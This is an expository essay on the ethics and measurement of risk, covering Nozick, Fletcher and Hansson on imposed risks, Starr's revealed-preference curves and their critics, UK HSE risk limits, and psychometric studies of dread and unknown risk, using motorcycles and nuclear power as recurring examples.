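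Perhaps people have a right only against risks above some threshold. Nozick doubted that defenders of natural rights could justify any particular threshold, because they traditionally hold that stealing even a penny violates a right. If the threshold applied to each activity separately, the total risk could also exceed it. With a limit of one micromort per factory, ten factories that each imposed 0.9 would all be legal, and residents would bear nine micromorts. If the limit applied to the total, some authority would have to divide it among the factories. Holm's *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* finds serious practical problems with both thresholds and compensation, and concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

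Nozick admitted that he did not have a full solution. He observed that mining and railways may endanger a passer-by as much as forcing him to play Russian roulette with a many-chambered gun, an image that Stuart Russell also uses against AI companies. Society might forbid the roulette but allow mining and railways because it values them more. However, Nozick could not say who would be entitled to make that judgement where no state existed.

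Nozick also asked what people owe those they stop from taking risks. A driver with epilepsy might never hurt anyone, but a driving ban would seriously disadvantage him in a society built around cars. Nozick thought that the people made safer by the ban should compensate him, for example by paying for taxis. They would owe nothing to someone who wanted to play Russian roulette on others, or to a manufacturer who had to give up a dangerous process but had other ways to make a profit. By the same principle, a town that banned motorcycles to protect pedestrians might owe something to riders who could afford no other transport, but probably not to those who ride for fun.

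Nozick developed these ideas to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that the attempt fails at every step. Even if Warren is right, the three policies are still a useful list of options, but Nozick admitted that he had left the principle behind the taxi payments rather fuzzy.

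Compensating people after they are harmed also works only if someone can pay. In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Hayenhjelm argues that it is wrong to impose a risk of more harm than anyone could realistically repair. This rule is attractive for disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them or leave nobody alive to receive the money. But nobody can repair a death, so a rule that covered every small chance of death would again forbid almost every action.

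### Risks that people impose on each other

Fletcher's *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972) is mainly about who should pay after an accident. He argued that a victim deserves compensation if the risk that injured him was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks he was imposing in return. Fletcher called such risks nonreciprocal. A pilot endangers the people in the houses below, who pose no comparable risk to him, so he should pay if he crashes into a house and injures someone, even if he flew carefully. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other compensation unless one was negligent.

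Fletcher used this idea to explain old cases that had seemed unrelated. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, a landowner's new reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the English courts made him pay although he had not been careless himself. Fletcher thought the result would have been different in textile country, where many landowners had reservoirs and each threatened the others. The underlying principle is that everyone has a right to roughly the same degree of security. Someone who exposes you to more risk than you expose him to owes you compensation if you are hurt, but you can't necessarily make him stop. Fletcher (1986) later described this approach as Kantian, and the rival test of whether a risk's benefits exceed its costs as utilitarian.

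In the city, the factory would stay open and pay for any death that someone could trace to it. Now suppose the same fumes came equally from every household's stove. One resident would still die each year on average, but nobody would owe anything, because each household exposed the others to as much danger as it faced from them.

This accounts well for ordinary driving between similar cars, but it has at least three problems. First, a reciprocal risk can still be foolish. If the stoves gave each resident 1,000 micromorts a year, a thousand people would die annually, yet nobody would have a claim against anyone else. Second, some people bear the risks without getting comparable benefits, such as a child who dies. Nozick raised this objection against the philosopher Charles Fried, who had suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death.

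The third problem is that road users are less alike than Fletcher assumed. He treated all motorists as creating and facing the same order of risk. But when a collision between a motorcycle and a car or truck is fatal, the motorcyclist is nearly always the one who dies. If equal risk is what matters, even a careful car driver who kills a motorcyclist should pay compensation. The motorcyclist's choice of a vehicle that offers no protection may be a good reason not to make the driver pay, but that reason doesn't depend on reciprocity.

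### A fair share of the benefits

Unlike the utilitarians, Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others. He thinks other considerations can override this right, and he tries out five rules for when they do. The table applies his rules to the factory, assuming it produces $100 million a year in benefits.

| Others may expose a person to a risk only if | What the factory would need |
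|---|---|
| The benefits outweigh the risk, whoever gets them | More than $10 million in total, which it has |
| Her own benefit outweighs her risk | More than $10 for every single resident |
| Her own benefit outweighs her risk, or several people face the same risk under an arrangement that benefits her | More than $10 each, or residents who impose the same risk on each other and all gain from it |
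| The exposure is part of a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A net gain for each resident from the system as a whole, including factories elsewhere |
| That system is also equitable | The same net gain, and a fair share of the benefits for each resident |

Each rule fixes a problem with the one before it. Hansson rejects the first because it lets some people profit from endangering others. The second, which requires a benefit for each person, would rule out driving, since a stranger's car journey across Stockholm does nothing for Hansson. The third allows driving because it lets people exchange the same risk, but it doesn't cover someone who lives near a factory whose product she never buys and uses a different product that endangers people in another town. To cover her case, Hansson considers the whole system of risks and benefits.

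To explain why he adds fairness, Hansson describes a society with two classes. The upper class lives in safety, while the lower class does the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society. Everyone benefits from this system, but few people would call it fair. Similarly, the factory might pay each resident $15 a year for bearing $10 worth of risk and send the other $85 million to shareholders in another city. Taken by itself, that arrangement leaves every resident better off, but it would probably fail Hansson's final rule.

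The best feature of Hansson's proposal is probably that someone defending a resident can ask why this particular woman should breathe the fumes, and the owner can't just answer that the fumes are worthwhile overall.

The worst flaw in Hansson's rule is that it is vague about what counts as "the system". Almost everyone gains from modern industry as a whole, so an owner could defend nearly any hazard as part of it, even one that benefits nobody nearby. It would help to ask whether the system would work just as well without that hazard. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and accepts that it needs more detail before anyone can apply it.

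### Judging before or after somebody dies

Suppose every resident does get $15 a year for bearing $10 worth of risk. Before anyone dies, the factory's owner can give each of them a good reason to accept the fumes. Afterwards, one resident is dead and the other 999,999 have $15 each, and it is much harder to see how the owner could justify the fumes to the one who died.

Contractualists hold that an act is permissible only if one can justify it to each person it affects, but they disagree about how to judge risks. Some consider each person's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*), and others consider how people will actually fare (*ex post*). The second group asks, before acting, how one could justify the act to whoever turns out to be the victim, so luck doesn't decide whether the act was right. Hansson describes an engineer who sends a heavy load over a bridge that has a 50 percent chance of collapsing,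 and nobody thinks she chose well just because the bridge holds.

The case for judging afterwards is stronger than a risk of one micromort suggests. Over ten years, the chance that the fumes kill nobody is about 1 in 22,000, so the owner can be almost certain of killing someone without knowing whom. Or suppose that the fumes are harmless to everyone except one resident, who has an undetected genetic condition and is sure to die. As far as anyone knows, each resident's risk is one in a million. A blood test would identify her, and few people would then let the factory run. If only known risks matter, the owner can keep his permission to run the factory by not offering the test.

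But judging afterwards may forbid too much. Ordinary traffic is also practically certain to kill someone, and most journeys bring nobody a benefit as important as a life. Judging afterwards could allow an ambulance service, because the patients it saves would have just as serious a complaint if it stopped, but it could not allow a trip to the cinema. Holm's *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends judging afterwards only as "a live option", and looks for the best reply to the objection that it prohibits valuable activities.

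The dispute also affects how much a society spends on safety. Hansson notes that governments pay far more to rescue trapped miners, whose names everyone knows, than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can identify. He finds the difference hard to defend, because the suffering seems the same.

### When consent is doubtful

Most of these problems disappear if the person at risk has agreed to it, which is why the motorcyclist seems an easy case. But Mill's conditions, full age and ordinary understanding, are less simple than they look. The law needs a fixed age, but a rider who buys a motorcycle on his eighteenth birthday is no better able to judge the risk or consent to it than he was the day before.

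Riders may also be misinformed. Someone who thinks a year's riding carries 100 micromorts, when the true figure is 840, has agreed to some risk but perhaps not to one this high. Mill discusses a similar case later in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, an official may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the danger is uncertain, the official should warn him and let him decide. Mill's argument suggests giving riders better information before considering a ban.

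Informing people about a risk also has limits. Hansson points out that when experts state a probability, an outsider also has to allow for the chance that they are wrong, which may be the larger part of the risk with a complex technology. Nozick suggested that people who fear agreeing to something foolish could bind themselves in advance by contract, but that is little help to someone who doesn't realise he has been misled.

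Nozick notes that people who take dangerous jobs receive higher wages for the risk, whether or not they are ever hurt. But the size of the extra wage depends on what other work they could get. A worker with several offers might demand $10 for each micromort, while one with rent due tomorrow might accept $1. The second worker accepts less because he is in a worse position to refuse, not because his life is worth less to him.

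For the same reason, staying in the city is poor evidence that someone accepts the factory. If moving would cost a resident $5,000 and the risk from the fumes costs her the equivalent of $10 a year, it makes sense for her to stay even if she strongly objects to the fumes.

Consent still matters when it is given with incomplete information or poor alternatives. Hardly anyone has full information and excellent alternatives when taking a job, having an operation or getting married, so requiring both would let the state overrule almost every decision an adult makes. It is more sensible to treat consent as a matter of degree. A courier who rides because he needs the money has agreed to the danger in a way that the factory's neighbours have not, but his employer still has more to justify than if he rode for pleasure.

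## What accident records say about the risks people accept

Most people think that imposed risks need more justification than accepted ones, but a regulator can't work out from that belief how much more. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, a 1969 paper in *Science*, Chauncey Starr looked for an answer in accident statistics. Starr, the dean of engineering at UCLA, assumed that society had found acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction. If so, the risks people already run show what they will accept, and nobody has to ask them. Inferring what people want from what they do or put up with is called *revealed preference*.

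### How Starr compared risks with benefits

Starr's method had four steps:

1. Count the deaths an activity causes and divide them by the hours people are exposed to it.
2. Put a dollar value on the yearly benefit to each person involved. For a voluntary activity, use what the average participant spends on it. For an involuntary one, use what it adds to the average person's income.
3. Plot risk against benefit on a graph where each step along an axis multiplies the quantity.
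4. Draw one curve through the voluntary activities and another through the involuntary ones, and compare them.

Starr counted electricity, for example, as an involuntary risk. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist who criticised the paper in the Washington Post in January 1970, gave Starr's figure as four deaths a year for every million-kilowatt power station. The United States then had roughly 300 million kilowatts of generating capacity and 200 million people, which implies about 1,200 deaths a year, or 6 micromorts per person a year. If everyone is exposed for all 8,760 hours of the year, the risk is about 0.0007 micromorts an hour.

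Starr estimated the benefit of electricity by working out how much smaller the economy would be without it. About 35 percent of the country's energy went into generating electricity, and energy use tends to rise with national income. He put the benefit at about $1,000 a year per person, almost a quarter of the national product per head. This places electricity on the graph at $1,000 and 0.0007 micromorts an hour. A motorcyclist who averages 30 miles an hour faces about 8.4 micromorts an hour at today's American death rate, some 12,000 times as much.

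Starr concluded that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones with the same benefit. He based this on the gap between his curves for the two kinds of risk. He also concluded that the risk people accepted rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He thought people seemed to judge other risks against the risk of dying from disease, which averages about one micromort an hour over a lifetime.

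### Otway and Cohen refit the curves

Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen were suspicious of how neat these results were. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), they complained that other people were quoting the results almost as laws of human behaviour, often without Starr's warnings. They repeated the analysis with his data and got very different curves.

| Data | Starr's relationship | Otway and Cohen's relationship | Risk multiplies by this if the benefit doubles |
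|---|---|---|---|
| Miners' wages and accidents | Cube | Proportional, after subtracting basic pay | 8 for Starr, 2 for Otway and Cohen |
| Voluntary activities | Cube | Power of 1.8 | 8 for Starr, 3.5 for Otway and Cohen |
| Involuntary activities | Cube | About the sixth power | 8 for Starr, 64 for Otway and Cohen |

The mining result was one of Starr's two sources for the cube law. Otway and Cohen objected that a wage mostly pays for work, since miners would earn something even if mines were safe. They put this basic pay for 1967 at $2.00 an hour and treated only the rest as payment for danger. With this change, the accident rate rose roughly in proportion to the payment for danger.

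Both relationships can fit the same data on miners. Suppose one group earns $2.50 an hour and another earns $4.00. The second wage is 1.6 times the first, and 1.6 cubed is about 4, so the cube law predicts four times as many accidents. The proportional rule subtracts $2.00 from each wage and treats the rest as payment for danger. That leaves $0.50 and $2.00, so it also predicts four times as many. Otway and Cohen's proportional rule isn't clearly right either. It attributes half of a $4.00 wage to danger, but the guides to industrial pay that they consulted attributed at most 10 percent. They also noted that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller ones had more accidents. An earlier study by Connolly and Mazur, which added other kinds of mine and more states, had found no good evidence of any relationship between pay and accidents.

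The involuntary curve was weaker still. It rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. Removing them leaves three points, or two if driving is counted as voluntary because drivers mostly choose to drive. A line can be drawn through any two points, so its fit would not be evidence of a relationship between risk and benefit.

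Otway and Cohen's two curves have different slopes, so they cross. Below the crossing, people would accept more risk from voluntary activities, and above it they would accept more from involuntary ones, which is hard to believe. Otway and Cohen thought there were too few data points to justify fitting curves at all, and fitted them only to test Starr's claim impartially.

The position of each point is also very uncertain. When Otway and Cohen measured the benefit of electricity by the output of the utility industry instead of the damage from doing without power, the estimate fell from about $1,000 per person to about $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit, this tenfold difference changes the accepted risk by a factor of 1,000, as large as the entire gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

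Measuring the benefit of a hobby by what people spend on it probably exaggerates that gap. In a short private memo, *Note on Starr's analysis*, Lederberg reasoned that the return someone expects from an activity should cover both the money they spend and the value of the risk. Suppose a motorcyclist spends $3,000 a year on riding and runs 840 micromorts. At $10 per micromort, the risk is valued at $8,400, so if he has judged sensibly, riding is worth at least $11,400 to him. Starr's method would record only $3,000. Under the cube law, correcting the benefit by a factor of 3.8 would explain a factor of about 55 in the gap. The correction would be smaller for a rider who cares less about danger. Lederberg listed thrills as a separate problem because danger is part of the attraction for some people.

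Lederberg also asked how to separate one activity from another, such as whether an analyst should group all knives together or sort them by length and sharpness. Starr's method needs one risk and one benefit for each activity, but an average for motorcycling combines drunk, unlicensed riders with careful ones.

Starr's conclusion about disease relied partly on the history of the car. As driving became safer, more people drove, until nearly everyone did and the risk had settled slightly below the risk from disease. He took that level as society's judgement of how much risk driving was worth. Otway and Cohen pointed out that Americans' disposable income rose about fourfold after inflation while participation in driving rose about sevenfold. People may have bought cars simply because they could afford them.

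Otway and Cohen agreed that personal control and the chance to avoid a danger seem to matter a great deal in whether people accept it. But they called any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk speculative, and thought it unlikely that a simple mathematical law links risk to benefit.

### Putting up with a risk is not agreeing to it

Better data wouldn't show whether the people exposed had agreed to the risk. Lederberg pointed out in his column that he could lower his own risk from electricity by paying for safe wiring, looking after his appliances and teaching his family about the dangers. His spending on these precautions was some evidence of how much he valued safety. He couldn't buy such protection from a nuclear accident, and wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate." The fact that he didn't move away was therefore poor evidence that he accepted the risk, and the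 same was true of the factory's neighbours.

Lederberg also objected to judging nuclear power by the number of deaths from ordinary electricity. If a reactor accident caused 10 fatal cancers, a limit of four deaths a year would allow one such accident every two and a half years. But nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, so the shortest permissible interval between accidents could be anything from 15 months to 125 years. The calculation also left out genetic damage and injuries to unborn children. Lederberg compared relying on such analyses to joining a poker game because it is the only one in town, and he did not expect society to win.

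In a letter from UCLA (1970), Starr replied that Lederberg had missed the point. He said he had described society's trade-offs, not recommended them, and had stressed that the analysis was approximate and exploratory. He had counted only deaths because this was the first phase of a fuller study. The nuclear calculation was meant to show that a company's wish to protect an expensive plant may lead it to make the plant safer than the public demands. He wrote that home wiring was irrelevant to this calculation because people use the same wiring whether their electricity comes from coal or uranium. But he agreed that Lederberg's point about personal precautions was relevant to the difference between voluntary and involuntary risks.

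This is a fair defence of the graph as a description of what happened, but a weaker defence of calling the risk "acceptable". An existing level of risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it only if they knew about it and had some power to change it, and accident records contain no evidence of either.

People often don't know how large a risk is. Otway and Cohen observed that accident records show how dangerous something was, while people's decisions depend on how dangerous it seems. People also take risks for prestige and other social reasons, and may hardly think about physical danger.

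Starr's method also treats whatever society has tolerated as acceptable, including injustices. If a factory endangers a poor neighbourhood for fifty years because the residents have no political influence, the method would count all fifty years as evidence that society accepts the risk. It also can't easily distinguish a level of risk that people have settled on from one they are still trying to reduce. In 1969 the American death rate per mile of driving was about four times what it is today, so many people evidently came to want more safety than they had. The method is hard to apply to a new technology for a different reason, which is that there is no long history of trial and error to examine.

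In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff helped to answer Starr with a questionnaire that asked people directly about risks and benefits. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) later questioned the idea of an acceptable level of risk, arguing that people choose between courses of action and accept whatever risks come with their choice. The same driver may take an extra risk to overtake a slow car one day and put off the trip home until long after the bars have closed on another, so neither decision reveals a fixed amount of danger that the driver finds acceptable.

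Fischhoff proposed that a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He compared a middle-aged worker who lives beside his plant for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents couldn't afford to move when the plant opened next door. A rule that limits only the risk would treat them identically, while Fischhoff's would also take into account what each of them gains.

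This resembles the rule Hansson rejected because it would forbid a stranger's car journey. Fischhoff avoids that result by judging the technology as a whole, since a person endangered by a stranger's journey may still benefit from cars in general. His rule could still let one unlucky person block a useful technology, so he treats it as a presumption. If a technology failed the test, its supporters would have to improve it for the people who lose out or explain why it deserved an exception.

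### Official limits in the United Kingdom

Some regulators have put the difference between accepted and imposed risk into numbers. In Britain the Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, first set out its approach in 1988, in a document on nuclear power stations. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the scheme to other hazards. It uses these yearly risks of death as guidelines:

| Yearly risk of death | In micromorts | How HSE treats it |
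|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 for a worker | Over 1,000 | Unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups |
| More than 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public | Over 100 | Unacceptable when someone imposes the risk "in the wider interest of society" |
| Between those limits and 1 in a million | 1 to 1,000 for workers, 1 to 100 for the public | Tolerable in return for a benefit, if it is as low as reasonably practicable |
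| Less than 1 in a million | Under 1 | Broadly acceptable |

If a factory's fumes exposed each of its neighbours to a tenth of a motorcyclist's yearly risk of death, that risk would be 84 micromorts, just inside the limit for the public. The owner would still have to reduce the fumes as far as was reasonably practicable, and the neighbours' anger could also count against him. HSE says its upper limits "rarely bite", partly because risks that high usually cause public concern, which often plays a larger part in the decision. Most British industries also do much better than the limits require. In 1999/2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, and in the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public each year.

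Public concern can lead to strict rules even for low-risk activities that people seek out. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that provide certain adventure activities. Few people had died on such trips, and the authorities normally reserved licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. But the public expected a very high standard of care from organisations that took young people into danger.

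HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It considers a major industrial site intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Suppose 5,000 people live near the site and such an accident would kill 50 of them at random. At HSE's limit, each resident's risk is 2 micromorts a year, a fiftieth of the limit for individuals. Starr's graph records the average risk per hour, so it can't show how many people die together.

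The tenfold gap between HSE's limits for workers and the public is far smaller than Starr's thousandfold one, partly because Starr measured risk per hour of exposure and HSE uses risk per year. A worker at the upper limit who works 2,000 hours a year faces a risk of 0.5 micromorts an hour. A resident at the public limit who is exposed all year faces about 0.011. HSE's gap is therefore about 44 to 1 when measured per hour.

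The two gaps also measure different things, because HSE's figures are ceilings that officials set by judgement, while Starr estimated the risks people actually ran and compared activities of equal benefit. Officials can change the ratio between two ceilings by revising the rules. According to a written answer in Hansard (2002), the legal limits on radiation were 50 millisieverts a year for workers and 5 for the public until the end of 1999, and then became 20 and 1. The gap grew from tenfold to twentyfold because the public's limit fell by a larger proportion.

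The most important difference is probably whose risk counts as accepted. Starr's voluntary risks included sports that people could easily give up. HSE's higher limit is for workers, who may need the wage and face dangers that their employers control, so their consent is only partial. HSE sets no limit for people who ride motorcycles for pleasure. Someone who rides 3,000 miles a year can run more than eight times the risk that HSE would let a factory impose on its neighbours.

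## What questionnaires show about fear of different technologies

Accident records show what people put up with, but not whether they mind. Researchers can find out by asking them, and what people say they want is called *expressed preference*. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, Stephen Read and Barbara Combs, reported a 1978 questionnaire that became the model for *psychometric studies*. In these studies, people rate many hazards on scales, and researchers use statistics to look for what explains the ratings.

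### The 1978 questionnaire

The 76 people who answered were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including motorcycles, cars, handguns, smoking, skiing, power mowers, vaccinations and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 and kept as close as they could to the original wording. Each participant did three things:

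1. Some people judged the risk of dying from each item, and the others judged its benefits to society. They put the 30 items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed five times as risky got 50.
2. Everyone then said whether each item's present risk was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. Anyone who answered "too high" also said how many times safer the item would have to become. "Acceptable" meant that more safety would not be worth what it cost.
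3. Everyone rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics.

The first two answers together give a level of acceptable risk. If people score an activity's risk at 50 and want it to be twice as safe, they would accept a risk of 25.

The instructions were to count everyone who might die, so the risk of motor vehicles included deaths among cyclists and pedestrians. The scores are therefore about total harm to society, so someone who thinks motorcycles are far deadlier than cars per mile could reasonably give cars the higher score.

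These are the average ratings that motorcycles and nuclear power received on the nine characteristics in 2013:

| Characteristic | Meaning of 1 and 7 | Motorcycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary, involuntary | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Timing of death or injury | Immediate, delayed | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Known to the people exposed | Precisely, not at all | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Known to science | Precisely, not at all | 2.0 | 2.5 |
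| Personal control | Uncontrollable, controllable | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Familiarity | New, old | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Number killed at once | One at a time, many together | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| Gut reaction | Calm, great dread | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Severity of an accident or illness | Certainly not fatal, certainly fatal | 5.1 | 5.7 |

The two differ widely on almost everything except how well scientists understand them and how likely an accident is to be fatal.

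The 1978 answers contradicted Starr's assumption that society had already settled on acceptable risks. Respondents said the risk was too high in half of their judgements, acceptable in 40 percent and could be higher in 10 percent. The risks they saw in the 30 items were also only weakly related to the benefits they saw.

Another result gave Starr some support. The risk people said they would accept rose with the benefit, though only loosely. The correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.42 among people who had judged risks first and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits first.

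In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 *Science* article reviewing this research, Slovic concluded that choice was only one of several influences on which risks people accept. Familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge of the risk and the potential for catastrophe also seemed to matter. Starr's thousandfold gap had made choice look like the main influence.

### Dread and unknown risk

The nine ratings overlap a great deal. People who call a hazard new, for example, tend to say that its victims don't understand it. *Factor analysis* describes overlapping measurements with fewer numbers. Suppose a school marks every pupil in nine subjects. Pupils who do well in algebra usually do well in physics, and those who do well in French usually do well in history. Two numbers for each pupil, one for science and one for the humanities, would then reproduce most of the nine marks. The calculation finds such groupings,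 and the researcher chooses names for them.

Two factors accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the 1978 ratings. Slovic later called them *unknown risk* and *dread risk*. A hazard scores high on unknown risk if it is new, slow to do harm and poorly understood. It scores high on dread risk if people fear it instinctively and think it is fatal and could kill many at once.

The factor that voluntariness is linked to varies from study to study. A rating's *loading* on a factor measures how strongly the two are linked, and works like a correlation. In 1978 voluntariness had a loading of 0.89 on unknown risk and 0.03 on dread, so whether a risk was imposed had almost nothing to do with the dread factor. In the larger studies that Slovic and his colleagues ran soon afterwards, imposed risks did form part of dread, along with uncontrollable ones. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that voluntariness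 was linked about equally to both factors, with loadings of 0.64 and 0.65. The claim that people dread imposed risks is therefore true for some lists of hazards and some groups of people, but it was not true in the first study.

Slovic's 1987 article contains the best-known picture of these results, a map of 81 hazards on which dread increases to the right and unknown risk increases towards the top. Nuclear reactor accidents are at the far upper right. Motorcycles are at the lower left, among familiar hazards such as bicycles and power mowers. Slovic reported that the more dreaded a hazard was, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Researchers have since used similar scales to ask about AI.

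The same article has a table showing how four groups ranked the original 30 items by risk, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Group | Motorcycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 5 | 1 |
| College students | 6 | 1 |
| Members of a business and professional club | 2 | 8 |
| Professional risk experts | 6 | 20 |

Everyone ranked motorcycles near the top for risk, even though they score low on dread. A low dread score therefore doesn't mean that people think an activity is safe. They know motorcycles kill people, and can think about it calmly.

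The experts and the League members ranked the risk of nuclear power 19 places apart. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths in a typical year quite closely, and by that measure nuclear power had done little harm. But when Slovic and his colleagues asked League members and students to estimate deaths in a typical year, both groups also gave nuclear power the fewest of all 30 items. What they feared was a major accident. Opponents of nuclear power expected one within their lifetimes, and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands of people or even millions.

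The table also shows how much "the public" varies. The club members were laypeople too, and they ranked motorcycles well above nuclear power.

### What later studies repeated

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through an online labour market and kept the answers of 75, after removing people who had not read the instructions. The order in which these people ranked the hazards was strikingly similar to the order in 1978, with a correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again described most of the variation. The findings about acceptable risk did much worse:

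| Result | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements that a risk was too high | 50% | 26% |
| Share of judgements that a risk was acceptable | 40% | 66% |
| Variation described by unknown risk | 59% | 47% |
| Variation described by dread | 21% | 37% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with the reduction people wanted | 0.66 to 0.75 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
| Correlation of benefit with acceptable risk | 0.31 to 0.42 | −0.19 to −0.12 |

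The last row matters most for Starr, because it removes the main support the 1978 answers had given him. Some of the individual answers behind it are also hard to believe. In 2013 people gave handguns the highest risk score, yet on average thought that their risk was about right. The same people wanted skiing to be between 7 and 12 times safer. Probably few people can sensibly answer the question "how many times safer would it have to be?"

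The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the number of hazards limits the precision of these correlations however many people take part. With 30 hazards, a measured correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.68, and one of −0.19 with anything from −0.52 to 0.18. The ranges overlap. Toby Wise made the same point as a reviewer of a planned replication, in comments published with Chambers (2022), *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. The plan had only 14 main hazards, and Wise warned that this might be too few to detect anything but a strong correlation. He also noted that nobody had yet made a well-powered or preregistered attempt to repeat the 1978 findings, which is surprising for such a famous study. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their plan before they collect the data.)

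*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) reports a larger replication, in which 382 people answered questions about 24 activities and technologies, including nine added to cover newer worries such as global warming and fake news. Unlike the earlier participants, each person rated both risks and benefits. The dread and unknown risk factors appeared again in the averages, but individual answers gave them only modest support.

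### What averages hide about individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had been making this complaint for years. In *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, he calculated that the psychometric approach explains only about 20 percent of the variance in perceived risk, and even less of the variance in what people accept. He called its apparent success a statistical illusion that came from analysing averages. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he added that repeating the findings proves little if nearly every study uses the same misleading method.

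Averaging people's answers can increase the share of variance a theory explains, even when the theory and the people stay the same. Suppose the hazards' averages have a variance of 1, and people's answers about each hazard have a variance of 4. Even a theory that predicted every average perfectly would explain just 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 percent, of the variance in individual answers. If a researcher averages the answers of 75 people for each hazard, the variance from disagreement falls to 4 ÷ 75, or about 0.05. The same theory then explains 1 ÷ 1.05, or about 95 percent, of the variance in the averages.

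In 2013, the two factors explained about 60 percent of the variance in average perceived risk. This is compatible with Sjöberg's 20 percent, which refers to individual ratings rather than averages. Someone explaining why Americans as a whole worry more about reactors than about food colouring can reasonably use averages, so "illusion" seems too harsh there. The criticism is much stronger against anyone who uses the factors to explain why one person fears nuclear power and her neighbour doesn't. Even that criticism is open to question, since *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that factors of this kind explain more about individuals than researchers had supposed.

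Averages can also completely hide a relationship. In 2013, average risk and average benefit were unrelated across the 30 hazards, but Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found a very strong inverse relationship within individual answers. The riskier a person considered a hazard, the less useful they tended to consider it. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022) found the same strong inverse relationship for three technologies in two well-powered studies.

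Both patterns can be true at once. If one person scores nuclear power at 90 for risk and 20 for benefit, and another scores it at 20 for risk and 90 for benefit, each sees almost no trade-off, but their average scores for risk and benefit are both 55. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that people consider nuclear power fairly dangerous and fairly useful, although neither person thinks so.

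### Whether choice matters in itself

Motorcycles and nuclear power show why the effect of choice is hard to isolate. In 2013 people scored the benefit to society at 58 for nuclear power and 27 for motorcycles, but they would accept nearly the same risk from both, about 25. Starr would have expected this stricter standard for nuclear power, because riders choose to ride and hardly anyone chooses to be exposed to a reactor. But nuclear power is also much more catastrophic, more dreaded and harder to control, and any of these differences could explain the result.

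According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a summary of their chapter on perceived risk, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested in 1980 that people may demand strict standards for imposed risks because so many of these risks could kill large numbers at once, rather than because people did not choose them. The acceptable level of risk was also more closely related to benefit than to voluntariness.

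Some ordinary hazards fit this suggestion. In 2013, people rated electric power, X-rays and vaccinations as more imposed than the average item on the list, but dreaded all three less than average. X-rays are an especially useful example because they expose people to radiation, as a reactor accident would, but nobody expects an X-ray machine to kill many people at once.

Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, tested the idea more formally. They took ratings that 175 people had given to 90 hazards for Slovic and his colleagues, left out six items such as warfare and terrorism, and used regression, which estimates the effect of one rating while holding others constant. When they considered voluntariness alone, a hazard one standard deviation more involuntary than another was 0.39 standard deviations more dreaded and 0.20 standard deviations higher in perceived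 risk. When they added eight other variables, including catastrophic potential, fairness, the threat to future generations and the pleasure people got from the activity, these coefficients fell to −0.03 and −0.01.

Gregory and Mendelsohn suggested that voluntariness may just be a proxy for fairness or personal benefit. People choose activities they enjoy, and respondents rated enjoyable things lower for both dread and risk. On this view, motorcycling seems less frightening than its death rate would suggest because riding is fun, and people's choice to ride is a sign that they enjoy it.

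Their results don't support catastrophe as the whole explanation either. People dreaded catastrophic hazards somewhat more but didn't rate them as riskier overall, probably because smoking and drinking, which kill people one at a time, scored very high for risk. The best predictor of both dread and perceived risk was the threat to future generations, which the 1978 questionnaire had not included.

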